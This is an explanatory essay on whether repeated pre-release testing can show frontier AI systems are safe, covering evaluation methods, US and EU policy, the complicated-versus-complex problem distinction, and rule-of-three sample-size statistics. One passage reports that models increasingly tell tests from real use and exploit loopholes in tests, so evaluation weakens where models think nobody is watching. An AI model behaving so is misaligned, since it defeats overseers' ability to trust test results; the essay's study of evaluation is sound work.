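# Whether repeated testing can establish the safety of frontier AI systems

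## What would it mean to establish safety by testing?

A frontier AI system is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, together with the tools and safeguards it runs with. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI build such systems. "General-purpose" means a single model does many kinds of work. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says these models are good at writing software, producing photorealistic images and answering expert-level science questions, but can struggle to count the objects in a picture. At least 700 million people use the leading systems every week. Much of the danger comes from the models' breadth, since a model that can find software flaws for repair can also help someone exploit them to break in.

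Developers test frontier AI systems before releasing them, and outside organisations and governments increasingly do too. An evaluation is any planned test of what an AI system can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. When evaluators observe no harmful outcome (a clean result), the developer will often treat that as evidence that release is safe. The strength of that evidence depends partly on whether safety is a complicated problem or a complex one. A complicated problem is hard but has a best solution that enough trials can find and confirm, whereas the conditions of a complex problem change while people work on it.

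### How evaluators test a model

The simplest kind of evaluation is the benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a fixed scoring rule. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of evaluation methods, gives the example of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects from real academic and professional tests. A safety benchmark can have the same form, such as a list of harmful requests scored by how many the model refuses. Anyone with the items can rerun the test and compare two models on it. But Grey and Segerie conclude that a benchmark score often fails to show the most a model can do or to predict how it will behave once people are using it.

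A capability evaluation is meant to find that upper limit. Testers try to bring out whatever ability the model has, a process called elicitation. They rewrite the instructions, supply software tools, train the model further on similar tasks, or get around the safeguards that would make it decline. Hacking is a commonly tested ability. According to The New York Times' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*, Irregular, a company in Tel Aviv, typically tells a model to carry out a cyberattack inside an isolated computer environment and says that the environment is a safe place for testing.

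In red-teaming, people or programs search for a system's failures and adapt their approach to the system they are testing. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, describes two ways of doing this. An expert may take the model through the known steps of a particular crime, or may start from a broad goal such as "make a lot of money" and see how far the model gets. This takes a lot of skilled labour, so the institute's experts usually tried each scenario only once.

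The last kind of test, the human uplift trial, measures how much a model helps people do harm. Researchers might give two groups of novices the same laboratory problem, let one group use an internet search engine and the other use the model, and compare the results. Because the task has to be harmless, it can only be a proxy for the dangerous one, and someone then has to show that it is a good proxy.

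Because some methods need far more resources than others, evaluators use the less demanding ones to decide where to apply the rest. The AI Security Institute set out a three-tier scheme that starts with automated tests. If these show a worrying jump in ability, staff add manual elicitation and some red-teaming. A large jump calls for full expert red-teaming and perhaps an uplift trial, which can take several weeks. The institute called the scheme a work in progress and left open how often a less demanding test would miss something that a more demanding one would catch.

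A bad result usually leads to a fix. The developer may train the model to refuse a class of requests, or add safeguards around it, and then test again before deciding on release. Patricia Paskov, director of standards at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, described this cycle in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. The developer can also disclose the bad behaviour or postpone the release.

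The cycle is often short. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models know about biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate the Astra model before its public release. It narrowed the evaluation to fit and ended up with four days. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation groups have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), other testers say they often share a single access point to a model with rival teams and reach their usage caps before they can run any large tests.

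### Three claims behind "the model is safe"

Someone who concludes from test results that "the model is safe" may be making any of three claims. Each involves a harm rate, the share of trials of a stated kind in which the system does something scored as harmful.

1. The test claim: in the conditions that the evaluators tested, the harm rate is below a stated number.
2. The use claim: in real use, the harm rate is below that number.
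3. The acceptability claim: that level of risk is acceptable.

Suppose a developer sets the limit at one harmful answer in 10,000 and gives a chatbot 20,000 requests for help with fraud, all of which it refuses. Even the claim that the chatbot meets the limit on requests of this kind needs statistical support, because the 20,000 are only a sample of those the developer might have written. The claim that it meets the limit in public use also requires that the test requests resemble the ones real fraudsters send, and that the chatbot behaves the same way in testing as it does with the public. Testing another 20,000 requests from the same list would not show whether either condition holds.

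Suppose the use claim is true, and one in a hundred of those 700 million weekly users sends one such request a week. The system would then receive 7 million of these requests a week, and a harm rate just under the limit would mean almost 700 harmful answers. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the answers make possible, since the same harm rate could produce 700 usable scam letters or 700 usable recipes for a pathogen. The test results cannot settle whether the risk is tolerable, and the people who bear it may not agree.

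Bad test results need interpreting as much as good ones do, because the test claim can be false even when the use claim is true. A skilled red team that attacks a model for weeks may produce a far higher harm rate than ordinary use would.

Capability evaluations avoid some of this problem. If a model cannot explain how to culture a pathogen, its harm rate for that request is zero in every setting, so testers do not have to sample the settings in which people might ask. This argument is only as strong as the testers' attempts to elicit the capability, and the AI Security Institute wrote that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to reach what a well-motivated attacker could get out of a model. The argument has also become harder to make for biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues record that in 2025 several companies could not rule out, from their pre-release tests, that new models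 would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons, and released the models with additional safeguards. The case for safety was then a use claim again, because it depended on how well the safeguards would hold up in use.

### What hangs on the results

Developers have tied their own decisions to evaluations. By Bengio and colleagues' count, twelve companies published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025, which describes how a company plans to manage risk as its models become more capable. Grey and Segerie call this use of evaluations an "evaluation gate". Their example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as it stood in 2025, which set out safety levels modelled on biological laboratories' containment rules, with stricter tests and safeguards at each level. Such a gate needs a threshold, and whoever sets it, in this case the company, has already taken a position on what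 is acceptable.

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models, to evaluate them by standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, and to carry out and document adversarial testing (in effect, red-teaming). Providers must also assess and mitigate the systemic risks. The article sets no maximum harm rate. NPR reported that the Act recommends third-party evaluators to large developers but does not require them.

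Federal arrangements in the United States are voluntary. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let the government evaluate their new models before release, according to The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026). An executive order of 2 June then directed agencies to draft a framework that lets developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

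On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord that commits each company to four layers of control. ANI's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text. The company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an "independent external auditor or evaluator" checks it again, and a committee of the board oversees them all. The outside evaluator only has to assess whether the company's "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". An auditor could find every control working as designed without forming a view on whether the model's harm rate in use is low enough.

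At a meeting on 3 December, the signatories agreed to hire their external auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The accord was still voluntary on 4 December, when AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) described a new push for binding rules in the Congress that begins in January.

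Illinois already requires safety audits, and California has passed laws to validate AI auditors (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026).

The federal proposals would attach quite different consequences to a test:

- The FRONTIER Act, which two Republican congressmen proposed in July with Democratic support, would set national standards for independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).
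- The American AI Security Act, a bipartisan bill of November, would give the National Security Agency 30 days, with a possible 30 more, to review a model before release. Deployment would generally depend on carrying out the agency's recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, though, the developer could go ahead, so a model could reach the public with the official review unfinished, as MeriTalk's account makes clear.
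- Anthropic's own draft bill would have registered outside evaluators regularly review each developer and its models. The government could stop a model only through a federal judge, and only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) sets out these terms.

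### What evaluators claim for their own results

The people who run the tests tend to claim less for them than this machinery might suggest. The AI Security Institute wrote that it thought the science was "too nascent" for independent evaluations to act as certification, by which it meant confident assurance that a particular system is safe. It said an evaluation could provide "a snapshot" of a system's capabilities and vulnerabilities, and a check on the developer's own claims. The institute wrote this between the Seoul summit on AI in May 2024 and February 2025, when it changed its name from AI Safety Institute. The statement is old for this field, and the institute has done a lot of testing since, but it remains on the page, below a note about the new name.

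Later assessments give little reason to think that the obstacle has gone away. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that reliable testing before release had become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, made a stronger claim in an open statement quoted by NPR, saying that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where the models believe nobody is watching.

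In an NPR article published the week of the accord, most of the evaluators' doubts concerned the step from the test claim to the use claim. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, said it was very difficult to make sure that results "tell us much outside of the specific settings" of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that widening the scope from a model to a system, and then to several agents working together, adds more sources of variance at each step.

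The same article reports other concerns that bear on the claim about testing. Outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice of a release, said Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another group that studies AI capabilities. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, blamed this on the developers' bargaining power, which lets them all but dictate the terms. Independence is also a problem, because Accenture, whose staff are to work inside Anthropic as embedded evaluators, has a business relationship with another part of the company to promote the use of its AI tools. Developers have the most interest in a clean result, yet they have a large say in how long evaluators can look for a bad one and with what access, though this doesn't show that any particular result is wrong.

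These evaluators still see value in their work. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group of evaluators, told NPR that evaluation results are among the best evidence there is about the safety of these models, though he found it hard to say at any given time whether the evaluations were sufficient. Mallen said there is now "pretty strong evidence" that when current systems complete tasks in ways people do not want, they are not doing so in pursuit of some very long-term goal beyond the task. That is good news, but it is a much smaller claim than "the model is safe". It covers only one kind of motive in the models of 2026, and the next generation will need testing again.

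## How do complicated problems differ from complex ones?

The distinction between complicated and complex problems is older than frontier AI. It comes from people thinking about city planning, public health care and company management, who separated the two kinds of problem in different ways and did not always use the same terms for them.

### Tame and wicked problems

By the end of the 1960s many Americans were protesting against the work of planners, teachers, highway engineers and the police. Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, asked why this was happening just as those professions were getting good at their jobs. They argued that the professions had finished the easier work. Engineers had paved the streets, piped in clean water and built sewers when nearly everyone agreed that cities needed them. People disagreed about how to define the problems that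 remained, such as poverty and street crime.

Rittel and Webber call a problem "tame" when its goal is clear and people can tell whether they have reached it. Examples include solving an equation, working out the structure of an unknown chemical compound, and forcing checkmate in five moves. "Wicked" problems, roughly in the sense of "tricky" or "malignant" rather than immoral, lack both features. They include nearly all public policy problems, according to Rittel and Webber, such as where to build a freeway and how to set a tax rate. Rittel and Webber list ten properties of wicked problems, which overlap a good deal, and about half of them bear directly on what a trial can show.

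A wicked problem has no definitive formulation. Someone who blames poverty on a weak economy will look to economic policy for a remedy, someone who blames a lack of skills will look to schools, and someone who blames ill health will look to clinics. Each description already points to a solution, so nobody can define the problem first and look for solutions afterwards.

It also has no stopping rule. A chess player who finds checkmate knows the work is over, but a planner could always keep studying the problem and perhaps find a better plan. In practice, planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience.

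Complex problems also have no ultimate test of a solution. A plan's effects spread for years, reaching people the planner never considered, and later harm can outweigh early benefit. A new road might please everyone in its first year but empty the shops along the old road by its tenth. Someone assessing the road after one year and someone assessing it after ten could then reach opposite conclusions, both from accurate data.

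Rittel and Webber describe every attempt at a wicked problem as a "one-shot operation". A lost game of chess does no harm to the next game, so players can learn by losing. A city cannot build a freeway to see how it works and then remove it, because by then it has spent the money and people have moved out of their homes. An experimental school curriculum affects its pupils into adult life. People usually learn from tests by trial and error, but with wicked problems the errors do serious harm, and each attempt to undo one creates another wicked problem.

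Rittel and Webber hold that every wicked problem is "essentially unique", which limits how much planners can learn from other people's attempts. Their example is a city that plans a subway and looks to San Francisco's. Even if the two cities have similar downtowns and track layouts, differences in where people live and how they commute may matter more. On their view, the San Francisco design might still work well elsewhere, but a list of similarities is not enough to show in advance that it will.

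People can keep disagreeing about what results mean even after they have them. Suppose a city hires more police officers, believing this will reduce crime, and over the following years both arrests and offences rise. Supporters can reply that offences would have risen even faster without the extra officers, or that the city has not waited long enough. Rittel and Webber conclude that no crucial test of the belief is possible, since nobody can rerun those years with the old police force.

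To optimise the route of a freeway, an analyst needs a set of possible routes, constraints such as the budget, and a function that scores each route. A computer can then search for the highest-scoring route. Rittel and Webber say that drawing up these inputs is the wicked part of the problem, and very likely matters more than the search.

Suppose a city is choosing between two routes. Route A saves each commuter 10 minutes and destroys 200 homes, while route B saves 6 minutes and destroys 20 homes. Let a route's score be *w* × (minutes saved) − (homes destroyed), where *w* is the number of homes the city would give up to save every commuter one minute. Route A then scores 10*w* − 200 and route B scores 6*w* − 20, so A scores higher if *w* is above 45 and B scores higher if it is below. Even if engineers measure the minutes and count the homes exactly, the choice still depends on *w*, which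 they can't find by measuring the routes.

### The recipe, the rocket and the child

*Complicated and Complex Systems* (Glouberman and Zimmerman, 2002), a discussion paper for a Canadian government commission on health care, distinguishes simple, complicated and complex problems using three examples. Following a recipe is a simple problem. Cooks have tested the recipe so that others can repeat it, and someone with no particular expertise can expect a good result. Sending a rocket to the moon is a complicated problem, which requires formulae, experts from many fields and a way of coordinating them. Raising a child is a complex problem, in which formulae have little application and expertise may help but is neither necessary nor sufficient.

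The comparison matters most for judging how much one success assures the next. According to Glouberman and Zimmerman, sending one rocket increases the assurance that the next will succeed, because rockets are similar in critical ways. Raising one child gives the parents experience but no assurance of success with the next.

A successful rocket launch is evidence about the next launch to the extent that the two are alike. If engineers redesign the engine in between, some of that evidence no longer applies. Raising one child is weaker evidence about raising the next, because the second child has a different temperament, and also has an older sibling and parents whom the first child has changed. A rocket launch rarely changes the conditions of the next one in this way.

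Glouberman and Zimmerman criticize health experts for treating a complex system as merely complicated. They retell the joke about a drunk who lost his car keys down the block but looks for them under a lamppost because the light is better there. Experts have well-developed tools for complicated problems and are tempted to use them where they can see clearly instead of where the problem is.

Their evidence for this diagnosis is thin. They point out that France, which had kept its health system stable and made only small changes, came first in the World Health Organization's 2000 ranking, while Canada came 30th after a decade of restructuring. But the two countries differ in many other ways. And if health systems are as individual as children, France's success with small changes is little reason to expect that they would work in Canada.

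Glouberman and Zimmerman write that people can approach all three kinds of problem with some optimism, and that parents look forward to raising a child despite the uncertainty. They also say that a complex problem can contain complicated and simple ones, although solving all of those would not solve the whole problem. For example, raising a child includes tasks such as giving the right dose of a medicine, which is close to following a recipe.

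### What to do about each kind

*A Leader's Framework for Decision Making* (Snowden and Boone, 2007), published in the *Harvard Business Review*, presented the same distinction to managers as part of a scheme called Cynefin (a Welsh word, pronounced ku-nev-in). It sorts situations by the relation between cause and effect and recommends a different sequence of steps for each kind.

| Situation | Cause and effect | What Snowden and Boone advise | One of their examples |
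|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Plain to everyone | Sense, categorise, respond: apply the established best practice | Processing a loan payment |
| Complicated | Clear to experts who investigate | Sense, analyse, respond: choose among several good practices | Diagnosing a knocking engine |
| Complex | Clear only in retrospect | Probe, sense, respond: try small experiments and build on what works | Finding out what people would use YouTube for |
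| Chaotic | Shifting too fast to establish | Act, sense, respond: restore some order first | The attacks of 11 September 2001 |

They add a fifth state, "disorder", in which people cannot tell which of the other four they are in. To get out of it, people break the situation into parts and assign each part to one of those four.

Snowden and Boone use a Ferrari as an example of a complicated system and the Brazilian rainforest as an example of a complex one. An expert mechanic can take the car apart and put it back together without changing anything. The rainforest keeps changing as species die out, the weather shifts or a farming project reroutes a water source. People can often explain afterwards why something happened in a complex system, but they cannot use the explanation to predict what will happen next, because the conditions have changed.

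In this scheme, complicated situations may have more than one right answer. A team designing a mobile phone could emphasise one set of features when a different set might have been just as valuable. Several designs can then tie for best in trials, but the trials still separate good designs from bad ones, which is often all the team needs.

Snowden and Boone recommend "safe to fail" experiments in complex situations, whereas Rittel and Webber say that every trial counts and leaves traces. Both can be right, because only some actions have a small, reversible version. For example, a city can close a street to cars for a month and then reopen it, but it has no similar way to try out a freeway.

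Even when a safe experiment exists, the conditions that make it safe may also make it less realistic. Drivers who know that a closed street will reopen in a month have no reason to move house or change jobs, as some might if the closure were permanent. The traffic counts from that month could therefore be a poor guide to the effect of a permanent closure.

A problem can also change from one kind to the other. Snowden and Boone's example is the scene in the film *Apollo 13* in which experts on the ground have to improvise a solution to the spacecraft's trouble from whatever the astronauts have on board. None of the experts knows beforehand what will work. On this reading, a flight to the moon, Glouberman and Zimmerman's standard example of a complicated problem, became a complex one partway there.

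Cynefin is advice drawn from practice more than a tested theory. Kurtz and Snowden, in *The new dynamics of strategy*, call it a "sense-making device" and derive it from several years of work with organisations. Snowden and Boone support it with cases from their own consulting. This is a reasonable basis for a way of sorting situations, but it does not show that managers who use it make better decisions.

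### Wicked and complex are different things

The Apollo 13 case also shows that a problem can be complex without being wicked. Everyone agreed that the goal was to get the crew home alive, and everyone would know whether the improvised solution had worked, so the problem was tame in Rittel and Webber's terms. "Wicked" refers mainly to values and to how people formulate a problem, whereas "complex" refers to how a system behaves.

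A problem can also have few of the features of a complex system and still have no answer that everyone involved must accept as correct. Suppose two sisters inherit a house that both want to live in. The house is predictable, and better forecasting would not help them.

In *Beyond the limits of knowledge*, a report on the safety of engineered systems, Judge, Elahi and colleagues distinguish complicated problems from complex ones by plotting them on two axes. "Systemic uncertainty" is how hard it is to predict what the system will do, and "societal divergence" is how far people's values conflict over it. Near the low end of both, engineers can rely on established methods such as fault tree analysis, which traces how failures of single parts could combine into an accident. Further out, Judge and colleagues recommend "coping" instead of "controlling", and warn that tools made for predictable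 systems can become dangerously inappropriate. They cite the collapse of large ocean fisheries, which they attribute partly to simplified scientific models whose results governments and the industry treated as certain when they built rules and incentives on them.

The two axes are not independent. Raisio, Puustinen and Vartiainen (2018), writing about health and social care, note that complexity can be a source of wickedness. If nobody can predict what a plan will do, each side can keep believing the forecast that suits it, and the disagreement can continue indefinitely.

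In *Wickedness and the anatomy of complexity*, Andersson and Törnberg (2018) distinguish complicated systems from complex ones by their parts and how those parts are organized. A complicated system, such as a computer, has many different parts arranged in layers, each fitted to its role. A complex system, such as a shoal of fish, has many similar parts that interact on one level and produce patterns none of them planned. Large human societies have both features, and their parts (people, firms, states) also have their own aims, compete with one another and keep inventing new things to do. Andersson and Törnberg call systems like these wicked. Such systems change unpredictably, partly in response to interventions. They also have no single overall measure of how good they are, because what is good for one part may be bad for another.

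This usage differs a little from Rittel and Webber's because it makes wickedness a property of the system instead of the problem. But in both accounts, the practical difficulty is that a society's conditions shift and its people disagree about the goal, often for connected reasons.

### Three criteria

Three criteria for classifying problems follow from these accounts, although the accounts were not written for that purpose. A problem is complicated to the extent that it meets all three.

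1. **Agreed measure.** The people concerned accept the same measure of success, and trials can find the option that does best on it. Such an option is a testable optimum.
2. **Stable conditions.** Whatever determines the result stays similar enough, from the trial to real use and from one use to the next, for the result to carry over.
3. **Shared verdict.** The people whom the decision affects accept the result as settling what to do, including how good is good enough and who bears the cost.

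An agreed measure and a shared verdict often fail together, but either can fail alone. All the districts of a city might agree that a new landfill should go wherever it least endangers the groundwater. A sound survey then finds the best site, but the district that contains it disputes the verdict because it already has two landfills. Conversely, two parents may want the same thing for their child and trust each other's judgment, yet have no trial they could run this year to find out which school will make the child happier at thirty.

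Opinions differ on how strictly to require stable conditions for testing. Luther takes a strict view in *Flight Testing Tomorrow's Complex Systems*, a set of slides on testing aircraft. He writes that once a system is complex, earlier testing is invalid for a future configuration, and that testers should not use statistical approaches at all. He recommends that they concentrate on testing the controls that keep the system within safe limits, and accept that its performance will vary.

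This is one specialist's opinion, and it seems too strong as a general rule. Repainting an aircraft changes its configuration in a sense, but nobody would discard its flight test results because of that. It makes more sense to check which of the old results depend on what has changed. That may be most of them if the change is to flight software that interacts with everything else.

Designing an exhaust manifold, the set of pipes that carries burnt gas away from an engine's cylinders, is a clear example of a complicated problem. A carmaker might want the cheapest manifold that fits the engine and survives 2,000 cycles of heating and cooling without cracking. Engineers can put each candidate on a test rig, count the cycles it survives and compare prices, so they have an agreed way to measure the designs and can test which is best.

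Conditions are also stable if the foundry keeps to the same alloy and casting process. The metal does not behave differently because someone is testing it. Andersson and Törnberg use this same part, the exhaust manifold, to show what a complicated system requires of its components, and ask the reader to imagine it competing with the engine. The carmaker, the foundry and the driver all want a part that does not crack. Even a rival foundry that loses the contract can run the same test and will get much the same result.

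The manifold also has a stopping rule. The engineers could keep improving the part indefinitely, but they stop once it meets the carmaker's specification. Someone chose the specification's figure of 2,000 cycles, and the choice causes no trouble because nobody affected by it has a strong reason to want a different one.

Even here, the test results don't apply to every engine. If a customer fits the manifold to a racing engine that runs far hotter, the 2,000 cycles on the rig are no longer good evidence.

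A city freeway does badly on all three criteria. People want it to shorten journeys, but they also care about noise, air quality, land prices and the homes in its path, and they disagree about how to weigh these against each other. Planners can calculate the best route for any given value of *w*, but they have no trial that shows which value is right.

Conditions are not stable either, because the road changes the traffic it was built to carry. Once it opens, some people move further out, others start making trips they used to avoid, and firms relocate near junctions. Traffic counts from before the road opened were taken in a city where people had arranged their lives without it. Another city's freeway offers some guidance, but the doubts Rittel and Webber raised about San Francisco's subway apply to it too.

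The most obvious difficulty is agreeing on a verdict. A commuter who gains ten minutes a day and a family who lose their home may accept every figure in the planners' report and still disagree about whether to build. If the city decides to count only journey time, it will get a clear optimum, but it will have solved a different problem from the one its residents had. Rittel and Webber thought it morally objectionable for planners to tame a wicked problem prematurely in this way.

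### Where the distinction is too sharp

A manifold and a freeway are convenient examples because they lie near opposite ends of the range from complicated to complex. Most problems lie somewhere between, and neither label fits them well. Rittel and Webber introduce their own contrast as a "cartoon". Read strictly, their definition would require a problem to have all ten properties, and many hard problems have only some of them. For example, a government may be unable to undo a policy but still have a clear measure of whether it worked.

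A system can also drift from complicated towards complex without anyone intending it. Judge and colleagues describe a power cut in August 2019 that affected more than a million users in England. It began with a lightning strike, and the disruption spread from the electricity network to railways, hospitals, water supplies and airports. Over the previous decade, much of Britain's generation had moved from large power stations to many small generators, but reviews of the incident found that some operating practices, software and design codes might still have been suited to the older, centralised network. The small generators that disconnected may have accounted for more of the lost power than the two major stations that shut down. Electricity supply had probably once met the "stable conditions" criterion quite well, but its years of good performance became weaker evidence after the network changed.

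Another difficulty is that the moon programme is the standard example of a complicated problem, yet Americans disagreed about whether it was worth the money, and no launch could settle that disagreement. A critic may argue that if the moon landing was complicated, then so is any other problem once people stop arguing about whether to take it on.

This is largely right, and it is close to Rittel and Webber's view that the methods of operations research become usable only after people have made the most important decisions. Landing a crew on the moon and bringing it back was the tame part of a larger problem that also included whether to go and what to give up for it. The rocket seems such a clear example because the usual account starts after politicians have chosen the goal. In *Wicked tendencies in policy problems*, Newman and Head also question the assumption that technical problems yield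 to step-by-step methods while social ones are wicked, using three cases in which scientific knowledge is central.

Turnbull and Hoppe (2019), in *Problematizing 'wickedness'*, reject the idea of wicked problems on philosophical and practical grounds, and argue that students of public policy already had better accounts of such problems before 1973. One reason to agree is that the difficulty may lie more in the politics around a problem than in the problem itself. The route of a road can be bitterly disputed in a city that has recently demolished a whole district without asking anyone, but fairly uncontroversial in a city that has earned some trust. If so, calling the route "wicked" treats a difficulty that people could change as permanent.

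Calling a problem wicked may also discourage people from trying to solve it. The label can give officials an excuse for not solving the problem, and Rittel and Webber's claim that social problems are "never solved" lends that excuse academic authority. The Institute for Futures Studies' *The wicked, wicked problems* argues that the concept rests on an outdated pessimism about the social sciences and has obscured how to solve the greatest challenges. The same article grants that Rittel and Webber were right that templates and simple rules do not easily solve complex problems.

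The charge of pessimism is partly fair to Rittel and Webber, who say far more about what planners cannot do than about what they should do instead. It applies much less to Glouberman and Zimmerman or Snowden and Boone, whose purpose was to recommend ways of acting. Raising one child well does not guarantee success with the next, but parents do not give up or do less for that reason. They watch how the second child responds and adjust.

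Given these objections, the distinction between complicated and complex problems is less tidy than a division into two categories, but more useful. The three criteria come in degrees. Conditions can be stable for a year but not for ten, and nine groups out of ten may accept a verdict. People can change some of this. A city can negotiate over *w* with the residents along the route, and a manufacturer can keep conditions stable by refusing to alter a design that works.

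The criteria also apply to each part of a problem separately. Whether a beam in one of the freeway's bridges will bear a given load is a complicated question that testing can answer, like a question about an exhaust manifold. Engineers should test the beams, and residents who oppose the road have no reason to doubt the results. But working on parts separately has its own risk, which Rittel and Webber saw in the policy of making small improvements. An office that computerises its paperwork may cut its costs but make its existing structure harder to change. Likewise, a city that has tested and paid for all its beams will find it harder to reconsider the route, although the tests didn't assess whether the route was a good one.

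## How much can a run of clean tests prove?

Testing works best on problems like the bridge beam. The equivalent for AI would be a system that stays fixed, independent trials, and test conditions that match real use. Evaluators rarely have all three, but this ideal case is still a sensible place to start, because a claim that needs a million clean trials under these conditions will usually need at least as many under worse ones.

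### The rule of three

Let *p* be the system's harm rate. The chance that a single trial passes without harm is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* independent trials all do so is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find out how high the harm rate could still be after a clean result, statisticians usually ask which value of *p* would have made that result a 1-in-20 event:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

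*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After *n* clean trials, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the harm rate is below about 3 in *n*. This is called the rule of three.

AdvBench, a widely used benchmark of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model refuses them all, the rule gives an upper bound of 3/520, or 0.58%. The exact equation gives 0.57%, about 1 in 174. The "95%" means that if the true rate were 0.57% or more, the chance of a clean result would have been at most 5%. It does not mean that this model has a 95% probability of being below the bound. That probability would also depend on what the tester had reason to believe before the test.

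A bound of 0.57% is informative, but it still allows many harmful answers. The chatbot in the earlier example received 7 million requests for help with fraud each week, and at a harm rate of 0.57% it would give about 40,000 harmful answers a week. Its developer had set a limit of 1 in 10,000 and seen 20,000 refusals in a row, but that run only gives an upper bound of 3/20,000, or 1.5 in 10,000. The developer would need almost 30,000 refusals in a row to show that the rate is within the limit.

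A model that is worse than the developer wants can still pass. If the true harm rate is 1 in 1,000, the chance of a clean result on 520 prompts is 0.999^520, or about 59%. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the chance is about 95%.

### How far a clean result should change someone's mind

In the single-author preprint *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) of APIsec Research Labs works out how much evidence of safety a clean result provides. Kaur calls the mathematics elementary and claims no novelty for it, since it is a special case of a bound that Hanley and Lippman-Hand published in a medical journal in 1983. Her contribution is a way to calculate, before anyone runs a test, what a clean result could establish.

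She compares two hypotheses. Either the model has an elevated harm rate *p*, or it has an acceptable rate that is some fraction *r* of *p*. She mostly sets *r* at one half, because a 50% reduction is what safety reports most commonly claim. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is its probability under the elevated rate divided by its probability under the acceptable rate:

Λ = [(1 − *p*)/(1 − *rp*)]ⁿ

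Someone who sees the result should multiply by Λ their prior odds that the rate was elevated. A ratio of 1 is no evidence, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence for the acceptable rate.

With 520 prompts again, a clean result has a 59% chance if the harm rate is 1 in 1,000 and a 77% chance if it is half that, so Λ is 0.77. Someone who gave the higher rate a 50% probability before the test should now give it about 44%. If the two possible rates are instead 1% and 0.5%, a model with either rate would usually produce some harm, but the one with the 1% rate is far less likely to produce none. Λ is then about 0.07, and the same person should go from 50% to about 7%.

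So the same clean result is weaker evidence when the harm is rarer. If neither model was likely to do harm in 520 tries, a run with no harm does little to distinguish them.

Let τ be the largest likelihood ratio that would count as good enough evidence. For example, τ = 1/2 means that the odds of elevated risk must at least halve. (Choosing τ depends on how much worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one.) The number of clean trials needed is then roughly

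*n* ≈ −ln τ ÷ [*p*(1 − *r*)]

and it grows in proportion as *p* shrinks. Kaur's sample sizes for four harm rates, with *r* at one half where it applies, are as follows.

| What a clean result should achieve | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of elevated risk | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Keep the chance that a model with this harm rate passes below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
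| Cut the odds of elevated risk tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds of elevated risk a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The second row is the rule of three again. It compares the elevated rate with that of a model that never does harm, so *r* is 0 and Λ reduces to (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Kaur's two theorems come from setting *n* in the formula to its maximum and solving for the harm rate. If an evaluator can run at most *N* independent trials, the boundary rate is about −ln τ ÷ [*N*(1 − *r*)]. *N* or fewer clean trials can give evidence of the required strength for any harm rate above that boundary, but not for any rate below it, however varied the prompts are. With at most 100,000 trials, an evaluator can halve the odds only for harm rates above about 1 in 72,000, and cut them tenfold only for rates above about 1 in 22,000.

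The boundary applies to the harm rate under a given scoring rule. A stricter rule that also counts borderline answers will record more harm, which can move a category of harm above the boundary. Kaur claims that if a category falls below the boundary, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for another kind of evidence. She does not claim that any particular category, such as help with chemical or biological weapons, falls below it. Those rates are disputed and largely unmeasured.

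### Common harms and rare ones

Kaur then checked eight evaluation suites against these figures. She used only the number of items in each suite and assumed harm rates based on published estimates, without running the suites on a model. The audit therefore measures what suites of those sizes could detect and does not rank their quality. Two of them do not test for harmful answers in the usual sense. XSTest's 250 prompts are all safe and are meant to catch models that refuse too much, while SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Kaur includes them because developers cite them to support the same kind of claim.

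Seven of the eight suites are large enough to test for common harms. At a harm rate of 1 in 100, 299 prompts keep the chance of a false pass below 5%, and only XSTest has fewer. AdvBench's 520 prompts are also enough for a tenfold cut in the odds of elevated risk, which Kaur considers a stronger claim than any that developers make in their current safety documents. She is replying to critics who conclude that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. The arithmetic supports her on this point, since a few hundred good prompts can provide strong evidence about whether a model gives harmful answers to one request in a hundred.

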